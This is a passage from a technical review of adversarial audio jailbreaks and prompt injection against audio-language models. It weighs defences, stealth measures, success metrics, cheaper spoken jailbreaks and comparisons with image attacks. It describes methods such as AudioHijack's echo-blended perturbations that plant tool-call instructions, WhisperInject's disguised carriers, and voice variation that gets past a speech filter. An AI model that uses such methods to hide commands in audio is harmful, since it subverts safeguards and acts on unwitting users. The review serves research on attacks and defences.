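
Alexos and colleagues report relative improvements of 45% to 300%. The 300% improvement was on the smaller model, which still gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the requests. On the larger model, the gain was 15 requests out of 66. They emphasize that four hours of harmful speech are enough, but the amount of harmless speech mattered just as much. With only 25 hours of harmless speech, the larger model did far worse than with ordinary safety training.

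After robust training, successful attacks on the larger model needed only slightly more steps on average than after ordinary safety training (19 compared with 17). The true safety rates are probably lower than reported, because the automatic judge recognized only 65% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe. Answers to harmful questions stayed as relevant as before, but this doesn't show whether the training made the models refuse more harmless questions.

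### A more robust tokenizer

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to the component that encodes speech. They first trained their tokenizer, ROSETok, on about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with added random noise, to rebuild the clean recording and match the features that Whisper computes from it. They then trained it on 2,000 recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

The team then ran the spoken-command test on each tokenizer's features:

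| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

The score of 62.4 is more informative than the 77.9 because ROSETok had not yet been trained on the attack. Training on the same attack used in the test raised the score to 77.9. ROSETok scored about four points lower than StableToken on clean speech. All these scores use the continuous features before quantization, so they don't measure how stable ROSETok's discrete tokens are.

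T-SemAttack's surrogates did not include ROSETok, and adding it would be a simple adaptive attack. The experiment measured only whether the model could still understand commands, not whether an attacker could make it answer a harmful request.

### Which defences have faced an attack built for them

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus compression | Yes | Needs training through the codec, then mostly succeeds |
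| Neural codecs | Yes, on speech recognizers | Needs a better estimate of the gradient |
| Attention classifier | Yes, a mild one | Avoids detection more often for a small loss of success |
| Adversarial training | Yes, on small models | Fails more often, even with full access to the model |
| Resampling and noise reduction | No | Unknown |
| Warning prompts, self-review and token masking | No | Unknown, but weak even against unprepared attacks |
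| SPIRIT and ROSETok | No | Unknown |

Adversarial training has the best evidence of lasting protection, since attackers with full access to the defended model still failed more often, but nobody has shown that it works on a model of current size. Compression and attention checks make attacks harder without preventing them. SPIRIT's 99% is the highest figure here partly because its test was easier.

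Defences also have to leave the service usable. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared attacks and defences on ten open models, measuring attack success, delays and refusals of harmless requests. They found that current defences make models more robust but worsen ordinary use. A company could combine defences, such as compression and an attention check, but an attacker could optimize against the combination too. None of these studies measured how much harder that would be.

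## Listening tests, success measures and benchmarks

A user who hears something odd in a recording may not play it to an assistant, which would also stop the attack. Papers often call their attacks stealthy or imperceptible, but they use these words for three different claims. The first is that listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the original. The second is that listeners hear no harmful request, even if they hear noise. The third is that listeners can still understand the carrier audio, however much noise covers it.

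A direct test of inaudibility would be to play listeners the original and altered recordings in random order and ask them which is altered. A listener who hears no difference would get about 50 out of 100 pairs right, and 59 or more less than 5% of the time. The studies below either used different questions or replaced listeners with software.

### What listeners heard

For AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen, Song and colleagues recruited 30 English speakers through an online survey platform. Participants decided whether each recording contained an instruction and, if so, whether it was harmful, harmless or unclear. The researchers included three silent clips and excluded anyone who reported an instruction in any of them.

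To disguise the spoken request, some recordings replaced it with music, sound effects or harmless speech. Others kept the request but played it at twice the normal speed. The optimizer applied the same speed-up at every step, so it tuned the perturbation to the fast version.

| Recording | Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, unaltered | Harmful instruction | 77% |
| Harmful request, perturbed | Harmful instruction | 83% |
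| Harmful request, perturbed, double speed | Unclear instruction | 65% |
| Harmless speech, perturbed | Harmless instruction | 73% |
| Music or sound effects, perturbed | No instruction | 90% |

These results support the claim that the disguises hide the harmful intent, though mainly because nobody speaks a harmful request in the music or the harmless speech. They don't show that the perturbation is inaudible, because a participant who heard loud static over a song would still answer that it contained no instruction. This attack also put no real limit on the perturbation's loudness.

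The results for earlier attacks show that whether listeners hear a harmful instruction has little to do with whether the perturbation is audible. *SpeechGuard* was the least stealthy of the three by this measure, with participants hearing a harmful instruction in 79% of its recordings, compared with 65% for Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method and 61% for VoiceJailbreak. Its perturbations were more than 60 dB below the speech in its own tests, but its recordings contain a plainly spoken harmful request.

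The study used only three recordings of each type. The recordings also seem to come from jailbreaks in which the user is the attacker, so there would be no victim to deceive. Chen, Song and colleagues relied on an automatic check for the clip that an attacker plays after someone else's question. They transcribed the audio with Whisper and had OpenAI's moderation service score the transcript for toxicity from 0 to 1. The undisguised clip scored above 0.3, and the disguised versions scored close to 0. Playing the speech at triple speed instead of double speed lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.02 without reducing the attack's success.

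A low score may only mean that Whisper couldn't transcribe the clip. A user who hears a burst of gabbled speech after asking a question might well notice it. A shorter clip could attract less attention. Half-second clips forced the planted reply every time with every disguise except fast speech, which still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers didn't report how users reacted to such a clip in a conversation.

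Dingeto and colleagues tested whether listeners could still understand the carrier in WhisperInject, which hides a jailbreak in a question about the weather. Six people judged, yes or no, whether each altered recording sounded like "How's the weather today?" All six said yes at perturbation budgets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The question included the sentence listeners were supposed to hear, which makes noisy speech much easier to recognize. Asking them to write down what they heard would have been a harder test. The sample is also very small. Even if a third of all listeners would answer no, all six people in a sample would answer yes about 9% of the time.

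Dingeto and colleagues also computed STOI (short-time objective intelligibility), which compares how the loudness of the clean and altered speech rises and falls over short intervals. A score near 1 means a close match. The average was 0.70 at a budget of 0.2, 0.65 at 0.3 and 0.59 at 0.5. The researchers conclude that listeners perceive only the harmless message. The test suggests that people can understand the weather question, but nobody asked them whether they also heard noise.

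They probably did. If speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a budget of 0.2 allows a perturbation with up to four times the power of the speech. The actual perturbations may be well below that limit, but the falling STOI scores show that they change the speech substantially.

### Blending a perturbation into room echo

AudioHijack, the prompt-injection attack by Chen, Wang and colleagues, tries to make the change sound like ordinary room echo. It cuts the carrier into frames of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each frame xₖ with its own short kernel hₖ:

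sₖ = xₖ ∗ hₖ

Every kernel starts as the same room impulse response h₀, recorded in a real room, and the optimizer then adjusts each one separately. To prevent clicks where the frames meet, the attack fades the segments into each other using overlapping 0.02-second windows. It then rescales the result so that its RMS amplitude matches the original carrier's. If x̂ is the finished recording, the loss includes the penalty

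‖x̂ − x ∗ h₀‖₂

which grows as the recording moves away from the carrier with natural echo.

Raising one value in a kernel by 0.02 adds a slightly delayed copy of that frame at 2% of its strength. The copy contains roughly the same frequencies as the carrier and fades when the carrier does, so the carrier helps to mask it. Additive noise, by contrast, can leave a hiss in pauses or at frequencies where the carrier is quiet. At 16,000 samples per second, a 15-second carrier has 75 frames, each with a kernel of 3,200 values, so the attacker can still adjust 240,000 values, as many as there are samples in the recording.

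Chen, Wang and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of additive noise, one with a hard limit on amplitude and the other with a penalty on its total size. They used five speech, five sound-effect and five music carriers on five models. PESQ is an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, and a perfect copy scores about 4.5.

| Method | SNR, speech | SNR, sound effects | SNR, music | PESQ, speech | STOI, speech |
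|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with an amplitude limit | 9.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 14.7 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Noise with a size penalty | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Echo-like blending | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

Blending improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 15 to 19 dB over amplitude-limited noise, but about 12 dB of that gain came from replacing the hard limit with a penalty, which doesn't depend on echo. Blending added the other 3 to 7 dB, with the largest improvement on speech. The comparison doesn't list each method's success rate, so a quieter method could be less effective.

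The choice of reference recording matters even more. The researchers measured the change from the original carrier for the additive methods, but from a version of the carrier that already had echo for blending. They did this to make the comparison fair, but it leaves the echo out of the measured distortion.

The choice of reference can change the signal-to-noise ratio greatly. A single echo at half the speech's amplitude has a quarter of its power, so the ratio is about 6 dB when the reference is the original recording. If the reference already contains the same echo, there is no difference to measure and the ratio is infinite. AudioHijack's 28.6 dB therefore describes how closely the attack resembles natural echo, not the original recording.

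An echoing reference may be the right comparison for a stranger's voice message, because the victim has never heard the message without the echo. It suits a famous song or a colleague's voice less well, because the victim may notice that the recording sounds as if it was made in a different room. Even against the echoing reference, a PESQ score of 3.16 suggests some loss of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the attack imperceptible and have published samples, but this evaluation used computed measures and spectrograms, not listeners' judgements.

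In the table, noise with an amplitude limit, which Chen, Wang and colleagues describe as substantial distortion, had a STOI score of 0.77. WhisperInject scored lower, at 0.59 to 0.70. The scores come from different recordings, but this is another sign that WhisperInject's noise is easy to hear.

### What counts as a success

Success measures vary as much as stealth measures do, and even an exact text match can be stricter in one study than in another. AudioHijack accepts the planted sentence anywhere in the output. AUDIOJAILBREAK normally requires the forced rude refusal to open the answer, and the researchers checked by hand the rare cases where it appeared later.

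This attack succeeded almost every time on the same eight models, whereas their rates of harmful answers ranged from 54% to 100%. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that a fixed phrase is easier to produce than a detailed harmful answer, and that safety training rarely covers rude replies to ordinary questions. A near-perfect success rate for a planted sentence is therefore a poor guide to how easily the same model gives dangerous help.

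Harmful answers need a judgement about content. Checking only for an affirmative opening, as in *SPIRIT*, can count an answer that turns out to be useless. StrongREJECT, one of the three judges for WhisperInject, considers the whole answer and computes

score = r · (s + c) / 2

where r is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 0 to 1. At the 0.25 threshold that Dingeto and colleagues used, an answer with a specificity of 0.5 passes even if it is completely unconvincing.

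Their optimizer also used GPT-4o-mini's ratings to decide when to stop, and could retry a failed run up to three times. The StrongREJECT scores came from GPT-4o, a closely related model, so the search may have favoured answers that this judge would also accept. Any such advantage was limited, because StrongREJECT still gave the lowest average of the three judges on both sets of requests.

The number of tries can matter as much as the judge, as AUDIOJAILBREAK's two success rates show. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, 10% of tries succeed, but 65% of requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰) succeed at least once in ten tries. If instead 10 out of 100 requests always succeed and the others never do, both rates are 10%. The gap therefore depends on how the successes are spread across requests.

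AUDIOJAILBREAK's tailored perturbations succeeded in 40.3% of trials on Mini-Omni. If every request had that same chance on each try, more than 99% of requests would succeed at least once in ten tries. Only 70% did, so repeating the attack helps with some requests far more than with others.

The at-least-once rate suits a user who attacks a model with their own recordings, because that user can keep trying. It overstates the success of an attacker who plays a clip after a stranger's question, because the stranger probably won't ask the same thing ten times. In the GPT-4o-Audio trial, for example, the chance of success on a single attempt would be lower than the reported rates.

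### Optimized audio beside cheaper attacks

A high success rate is less impressive if a simpler attack succeeds as often. Peng and colleagues built JALMBench because researchers had no shared audio dataset or framework for comparing jailbreaks. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) also supports such comparisons, with a toolbox for editing audio and a collection of spoken jailbreaks in original and edited forms. One of the stronger threats it identifies is query-based editing, in which an attacker tries edits on the target model.

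The February 2026 version of JALMBench provides the most direct comparison with optimized audio. Peng and colleagues ran the white-box form of AdvWave, which optimizes the sound, on three models, and it succeeded on 88.2%, 82.9% and 72.4% of requests. Two attacks that need no gradients, one using 600 random edits of the audio and the other using 40 persuasive rewordings, succeeded more often on the same models.

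Making many attempts can therefore produce a high success rate even if each one rarely works. If attempts are independent and requests are equally difficult, a 0.4% chance per edit is enough to reach 90% in 600 tries, while 40 rewordings would need a 5.6% chance each. The optimizer also runs the model hundreds or thousands of times before it produces a recording, so it doesn't clearly need less computation, but those runs use the attacker's own copy of the model. An attacker who sends hundreds of edited recordings to a commercial service gives the company many chances to notice.

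In their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues measured both time and success. They converted 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to speech, tested them on ten open models, and used a language model to judge the answers. Three attacks changed the wording. A literal attack is a spoken jailbreak prompt, narrative framing puts the request in a story or role-play, and content dilution surrounds it with harmless material.

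Two other attacks used up to 20 versions of each recording and counted as successful if any version worked. One varied the speech itself, including its language, accent, emotion and the speaker's apparent age. The other edited the finished audio, for example by changing its pitch or adding noise or echo. The last column of the table shows the average time divided by the success rate.

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
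|---|---|---|---|
| None, harmful request read aloud | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Literal jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Best of 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Best of 20 audio edits | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

Varying the voice had the highest success rate, but it took more than six times as long as narrative framing. Narrative framing had only one attempt, so trying several stories in the same time might have succeeded more often than the best of 20 voices. The comparison has no result for sending the unedited recording 20 times, which would show how much of the gain from editing comes from repetition alone.

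The time per success is useful for an attacker who will accept an answer to any of the requests. It can mislead an attacker who needs an answer to a particular request, because the model may refuse that request no matter how often the attacker repeats it. The times also include running an automatic judge, which an attacker could replace by reading the answers.

Feng and colleagues didn't test white-box optimized audio, but WhisperInject used the same 100 harmful requests. Its running time and StrongREJECT success rate imply 22 to 32 minutes per success, roughly 40 to 60 times as long as narrative framing. AUDIOJAILBREAK's optimization took 154 seconds on average, about twice as long as trying 20 voices. These ratios are rough because the models, judges and hardware differed. WhisperInject also hid the harmful request behind a question about the weather, while anyone listening to a spoken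 story could hear it.

### When an attacker needs optimization

A user who wants a harmful answer usually has little reason to compute a perturbation if putting the request in a story or changing the accent is enough to get one. Rewording and editing may also be the only practical options for a closed model, since neither needs the weights.

Defences can change which attack works best. In Feng and colleagues' tests, VoiceShield, a filter that checks spoken input, lowered the success rate of literal jailbreak prompts from 17.6% to 0.4%. The success rate of narrative framing fell to 16.2%, but the best of 20 voices still reached 44.1%. Attackers therefore don't need gradients to get past a filter that catches suspicious wording, at least on these models.

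A defensive written prompt was more effective, keeping every attack's success rate below 10%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. Optimized audio might be more useful against a model with such a prompt. AUDIOJAILBREAK overcame most of Qwen2-Audio's refusals despite a written reminder, but that test used a different prompt and different requests. A fair comparison would run optimized audio and the attacks that take less effort against the same defended models.

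Optimization is most useful when another person will hear the recording. An attacker who wants a meeting assistant to send an email to a particular address can't openly speak the instruction. Disguised voice commands like those of Liu and colleagues don't require access to the model's weights, but someone might recognize the speech. An optimized recording doesn't need to contain a spoken command, and the attacker can choose the exact text of the tool call. Its advantage over a disguised voice depends on whether people notice the perturbation, which a listening test with both kinds of recording could measure.

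## Comparing audio attacks with image attacks

Researchers perturbed images for several years before they turned to speech, and reviews often describe audio as the harder target. An audio attack could be harder to compute, less likely to transfer to another model, easier for people to notice or harder to deliver in the physical world, and the evidence differs for each. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls audio processing "a comparatively weak link", but it compares protections for audio with those for text, not images.

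### How the inputs differ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and 15 seconds of speech contains 240,000. Both vary almost continuously, so projected gradient descent works on either. A larger input can help the attacker. If a model were linear, with weight wᵢ on input number i, changing every number by ε in the best direction would shift the output by

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

With ε = 0.01 and an average weight of 0.001, the shift is 1.5 for the image and 2.4 for the speech.

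In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead treat the size of audio as an obstacle, because it makes attacks slower to compute. But they compare one second of audio (8,000 samples) with a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. The larger colour image has as many numbers as nine seconds of speech at today's usual sampling rate, so their argument is much weaker now.

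*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, gives other reasons why image attacks don't carry over directly. Speech recognizers of the time used recurrent networks, which process sound step by step and can make gradients vanish or explode over long recordings. Many also used beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts and has no gradient. These obstacles matter less for audio-language models, because Whisper's encoder is a transformer, a type of network that many image models also use, and the attacker can compute the loss directly from next-token probabilities, without a search.

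Speech recognizers first compute spectrogram-like features designed by human experts, whereas image networks usually start from raw pixels. This can make audio easier to attack. Abdullah and colleagues describe attacks that exploit mismatches between those features and human hearing. These attacks need no gradients and use fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds of computing. However, nobody had used this approach to hide a chosen command in clean-sounding audio.

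### The one-step attack

The best-known early evidence of a difference comes from Carlini and Wagner. On images, a single step along the sign of the gradient often fools a classifier. The usual explanation is that the network is almost linear near the original image, so the gradient there remains useful some distance away. The one-step attack failed on DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner attributed to the feature computation and the many recurrent steps. They called this failure preliminary evidence that adversarial audio has different properties from adversarial images.

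The comparison isn't quite even, because the image and audio tasks differ in difficulty. The one-step method is best known for making an image classifier give any wrong label. The equivalent on speech is garbling a transcript, and the method did that too. It failed only at the harder task of producing a chosen sentence. That task is no longer specific to audio, because an attacker who targets a vision-language model (a language model that takes images) also wants it to produce a chosen sentence.

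The benefit of a well-chosen loss carried over better from images to speech. Carlini and Wagner had found that such a loss could make perturbations against image classifiers smaller by a factor of three or more. On speech, a loss that stopped pushing characters that already matched the attacker's target lowered the average perturbation from −31 to −38 dB, making it about 2.2 times smaller. The improvement was guaranteed only for a simple decoder that picks the most likely character at each moment.

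### Attacking both inputs of one model

The fairest white-box test is to attack the sound and image inputs of the same model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, using encoders such as ImageBind, which place images, sounds and text in a shared space. They altered an image or a sound so that its encoding matched that of a chosen text description.

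The table compares the success rates of two attacks on one dataset. The earlier attack optimizes toward one description, while the paper's own averages over many plausible descriptions. In the classification test, an attack succeeded if the altered item received the attacker's label. In the retrieval test, the item had to come first in a search whose exact wording the attacker didn't know. For images, the table gives the range across three models.

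| Attack and test | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| One description, classification | 97.5–100% | 100% |
| Many descriptions, classification | 98.8–100% | 100% |
| One description, retrieval | 56.8–85.8% | 0.3% |
| Many descriptions, retrieval | 85.1–96.8% | 65.3% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that audio attacks are about as effective as image attacks. The classification results support this, but the retrieval results don't, because the audio attack with one description almost never worked on new searches. The perturbations succeeded every time in classification, so they could clearly move a sound's encoding. The difficulty seems to be matching unseen wording.

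The perturbation limits also differed. Pixels could change by 8/255, or about 3% of their range from 0 to 1. The audio limit was 0.01, which is 0.5% of the range if it applied to a waveform running from −1 to 1. Relative to its range, the audio limit may therefore have been about a sixth as large, which could explain part of the gap in retrieval.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) used the same numerical budget for the audio and visual inputs of a video classifier. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 0.1 and ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent. AudioSet, a collection of clips labelled by sound, is scored here by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Kinetics-Sounds contains videos of actions that make a noise.

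| Input attacked | AudioSet score | Kinetics-Sounds accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 86.5% |
| Sound | 0.310 | 85.6% |
| Video | 0.339 | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.182 | 5.0% |

The audio attack did slightly more damage than the video attack on AudioSet, but almost no damage on Kinetics-Sounds. Li and colleagues attribute the small effect on Kinetics-Sounds to the classifier's reliance on video. The 85.6% is therefore weak evidence of how robust the audio input is, because attacking an input that has little effect on the model's output can't do much harm. The audio attack also changed spectrogram features rather than a playable waveform.

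Neither experiment involved a language model that writes answers. Hussain and colleagues attacked such models, but they changed only the sound. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) compared both channels on current models, using plain words instead of perturbations. They added the same wrong answer to a video as synthetic speech or on-screen text, or put it in the typed prompt. The table shows how often the models chose that answer on WorldSense, a multiple-choice test about videos.

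| Model | No attack | Speech | On-screen text | Typed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 60.6% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | 14.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 43.4% | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 10.0% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 46.6% |

On-screen text misled the models more often than speech did in all 12 comparisons, across this set of questions and two others. This suggests that these models give more weight to written words than to spoken ones. It doesn't show that pixels are easier to perturb than sound. The result may also depend on the loudness of the speech and the size of the text, and there is no obvious way to equate the two.

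### Why equal epsilons are not equally noticeable

The same perturbation budget can be much larger relative to speech than to an image. Carlini and Wagner borrowed their measure of distortion, the largest change to any one value, from image research, where an epsilon of 8/255 is common. Suppose an image has an RMS pixel value of 0.5 and some speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB for the image but only 10 dB for the speech. In a pause where the background sound has an amplitude of 0.001, the same change is 31 times as large as the background.

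Even signal-to-noise ratios aren't directly comparable between audio and images, because much of an image's signal power comes from its average brightness. In both, the audibility or visibility of noise also depends on where it falls. Noise is easier to hear in a pause than during speech, and easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

The apparent loudness of a perturbation falls more slowly than its power. Abdullah and colleagues note that intensity must rise about eightfold for a sound to seem twice as loud. By that rule, cutting ε from 0.03 to 0.01 reduces a perturbation's power to a ninth but its apparent loudness only to slightly less than half. They add that a sound can be jarring even when the total size of the change is small.

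Audio researchers haven't settled on a standard budget either. The limits in the attacks covered earlier run from 0.0001 in *Never Stop Speaking* to 0.2 in the main WhisperInject tests by Dingeto and colleagues, a 2,000-fold range. WhisperInject's limit is more than six times the usual image limit. This might mean audio needs larger changes, but it could equally reflect a looser standard of stealth. The studies here don't measure how often people notice each kind of change when audio and image attacks succeed equally often, which a direct comparison of stealth would require.

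### The dispute over transfer in speech recognition

Audio attacks once seemed to differ from image attacks most in how well they transferred between models. Image perturbations often fool networks very different from the one they were made for, so Abdullah and colleagues tested whether the same was true of speech. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, changing only the random seed. They selected 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, then used Carlini and Wagner's method to perturb them so that one copy would output one of 11 chosen sentences.

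None of the 17,243 altered recordings produced its target sentence on another copy of the model, even among that copy's ten most likely transcripts. Nearly 240,000 recordings made with projected gradient descent also failed, although their perturbations could reach 5% of full amplitude. Training every copy with the same random seed made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random variations in how graphics cards carry out the training.

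To make the task as easy as possible, a further test targeted the model's second most likely transcript of the original recording. Perturbations aimed at this near-identical sentence transferred 6.5% of the time when quiet and 40% of the time when loud.

Counting only exact matches to the target sentence could hide partial transfer. If each character of a 13-character command had an even chance of carrying over, the whole command would appear in only about one in 8,000 recordings. But Olivier and colleagues counted matching characters and found no more than chance would produce between recognizers trained from scratch, so the attacks probably did fail to transfer. This result applies to attacks that aim for a chosen sentence. Perturbations meant only to cause a wrong transcript do transfer between some recognizers, such as from Whisper-small to Whisper-large.

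Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the perturbations failed to transfer because they were fitted too closely to one DeepSpeech model, and disputed the conclusion that an inherent property of speech recognizers was the cause. They started from the same gradient method but added simulated noise and limited the perturbation to frequencies from 200 to 4,000 Hz. For each of ten commands, they altered a two-second clip of a song and saved 150 versions as the optimization progressed.

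Five of the ten commands transferred to Microsoft's commercial speech service. Of the 439 saved versions of these five that worked on the original DeepSpeech model, 325 (74%) also worked on Microsoft's service. Only 163 (37%) worked on the next release of DeepSpeech, so similarity between models doesn't explain the pattern.

These rates overstate the attacks' success. Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five likeliest transcripts. The saved versions for each command were also variations on a single clip, so the test effectively covers ten cases. The perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 12 dB. The researchers show that transfer is possible, but under easier conditions than in the experiment they dispute.

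The researchers got better results with two-second clips than with other lengths, and in those clips the timing of the recognized sounds was closer to that of a synthetic voice speaking the command. This hints that attacks transfer when the perturbation resembles real speech, since such a perturbation should affect any recognizer that understands speech.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, built this resemblance into their attack. If v is a synthetic recording of the command, the perturbation starts as

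δ₀ = s · v

where s is the smallest volume the search can find at which every surrogate still transcribes the command. The attack then optimizes the perturbation on several recognizers with different designs, to avoid overfitting to one of them. It sends no queries to the target while preparing the recording.

Fang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on four online speech services, 16 open recognizers and, through a loudspeaker, two commercial voice assistants. The average signal-to-noise ratio was about 22 dB on the online services and 16 dB through the loudspeaker. This contradicts any general claim that audio attacks can't transfer. But the recording already contains a quiet spoken command before optimization, so the attack partly resembles a disguised voice command. Playing the carrier with only the quiet command at the same signal-to-noise ratio would show how much the optimization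 adds.

The results are therefore compatible. Perturbations fitted to one recognizer don't carry a chosen sentence to another, while louder or more speech-like ones can.

### Image jailbreaks also transfer poorly

Image attacks lose much of their advantage when the target is a language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a study of more than 40 vision-language models with different image encoders, language models and training data. The researchers optimized universal image jailbreaks but found it very difficult to make them transfer broadly. Optimized text strings that did transfer to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard had inspired the study.

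Attacks partly transferred between models that started from identical weights when one of them had received further training or additional data. They did not transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. Two-stage training first fits the connection between the image encoder and the language model, then trains the language model. The researchers infer that this connection is critical to transfer. They also suggest that an image may give the optimizer so many numbers to adjust that it finds a solution specific to one model.

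Much like image jailbreaks, audio jailbreaks work far more often on close relatives of the surrogate than on unrelated models that refuse firmly. Audio-language models, like vision-language models, connect a separately trained encoder to a language model, and a recording gives the optimizer at least as much freedom as an image. The poor transfer of audio jailbreaks may therefore have more to do with how developers build these models than with sound.

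Later image results are more encouraging for attackers, though the task is different. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues altered images using one encoder and tested them on others, where the attack produced the chosen label 31% to 44% of the time. These encoders only match images with descriptions, so the result doesn't show that an altered image could make another model answer requests it would normally refuse. The transfer test also didn't include audio.

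### Through the air and through a camera

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner's adversarial recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker, although image attacks already worked in the physical world. Audio attacks have since worked when played indoors, using the same method of averaging the loss over simulated distortions that image attacks use. For images, these distortions include changes in distance, angle and lighting.

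Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that sound degrades more than light on its way to the receiving device, because light passes from an object to a camera with little loss. They add that image researchers had fooled cameras with altered road signs on open streets, while audio researchers had mostly tested their attacks in rooms and offices. This difference could mean that audio attacks are less reliable outdoors, or only that fewer people had tried them there.

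Audio and image attacks also face different practical obstacles. An altered sign stays in place, so a camera has many chances to capture it, whereas a sound passes once and has to arrive while the device is listening. But an image has to be in view, while a sound can reach a microphone from behind or from another room.

### Which differences researchers have measured

| Question | Measured | Argued only |
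|---|---|---|
| White-box success | Equal in classification, with audio behind in retrieval on a smaller budget | Dependence over time makes audio harder |
| Transfer | Chosen sentences failed between copies of DeepSpeech, and image jailbreaks rarely transferred between vision-language models | Sound has some inherent property that prevents transfer |
| Stealth | No common scale | People notice noise in sound more readily than in images |
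| Physical delivery | Both can work, in separate experiments | Air distorts a sound more than it distorts an image |

Around 2020, there was good evidence from speech recognizers that audio is harder to attack than images, especially with transfer attacks. For language models, the claim is mostly inferred from those older systems. Researchers could test it on a model that accepts both images and sound, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, by optimizing each input toward the same target sentences. They would need to set the perturbation budgets so that people notice the changes to images and audio equally often.
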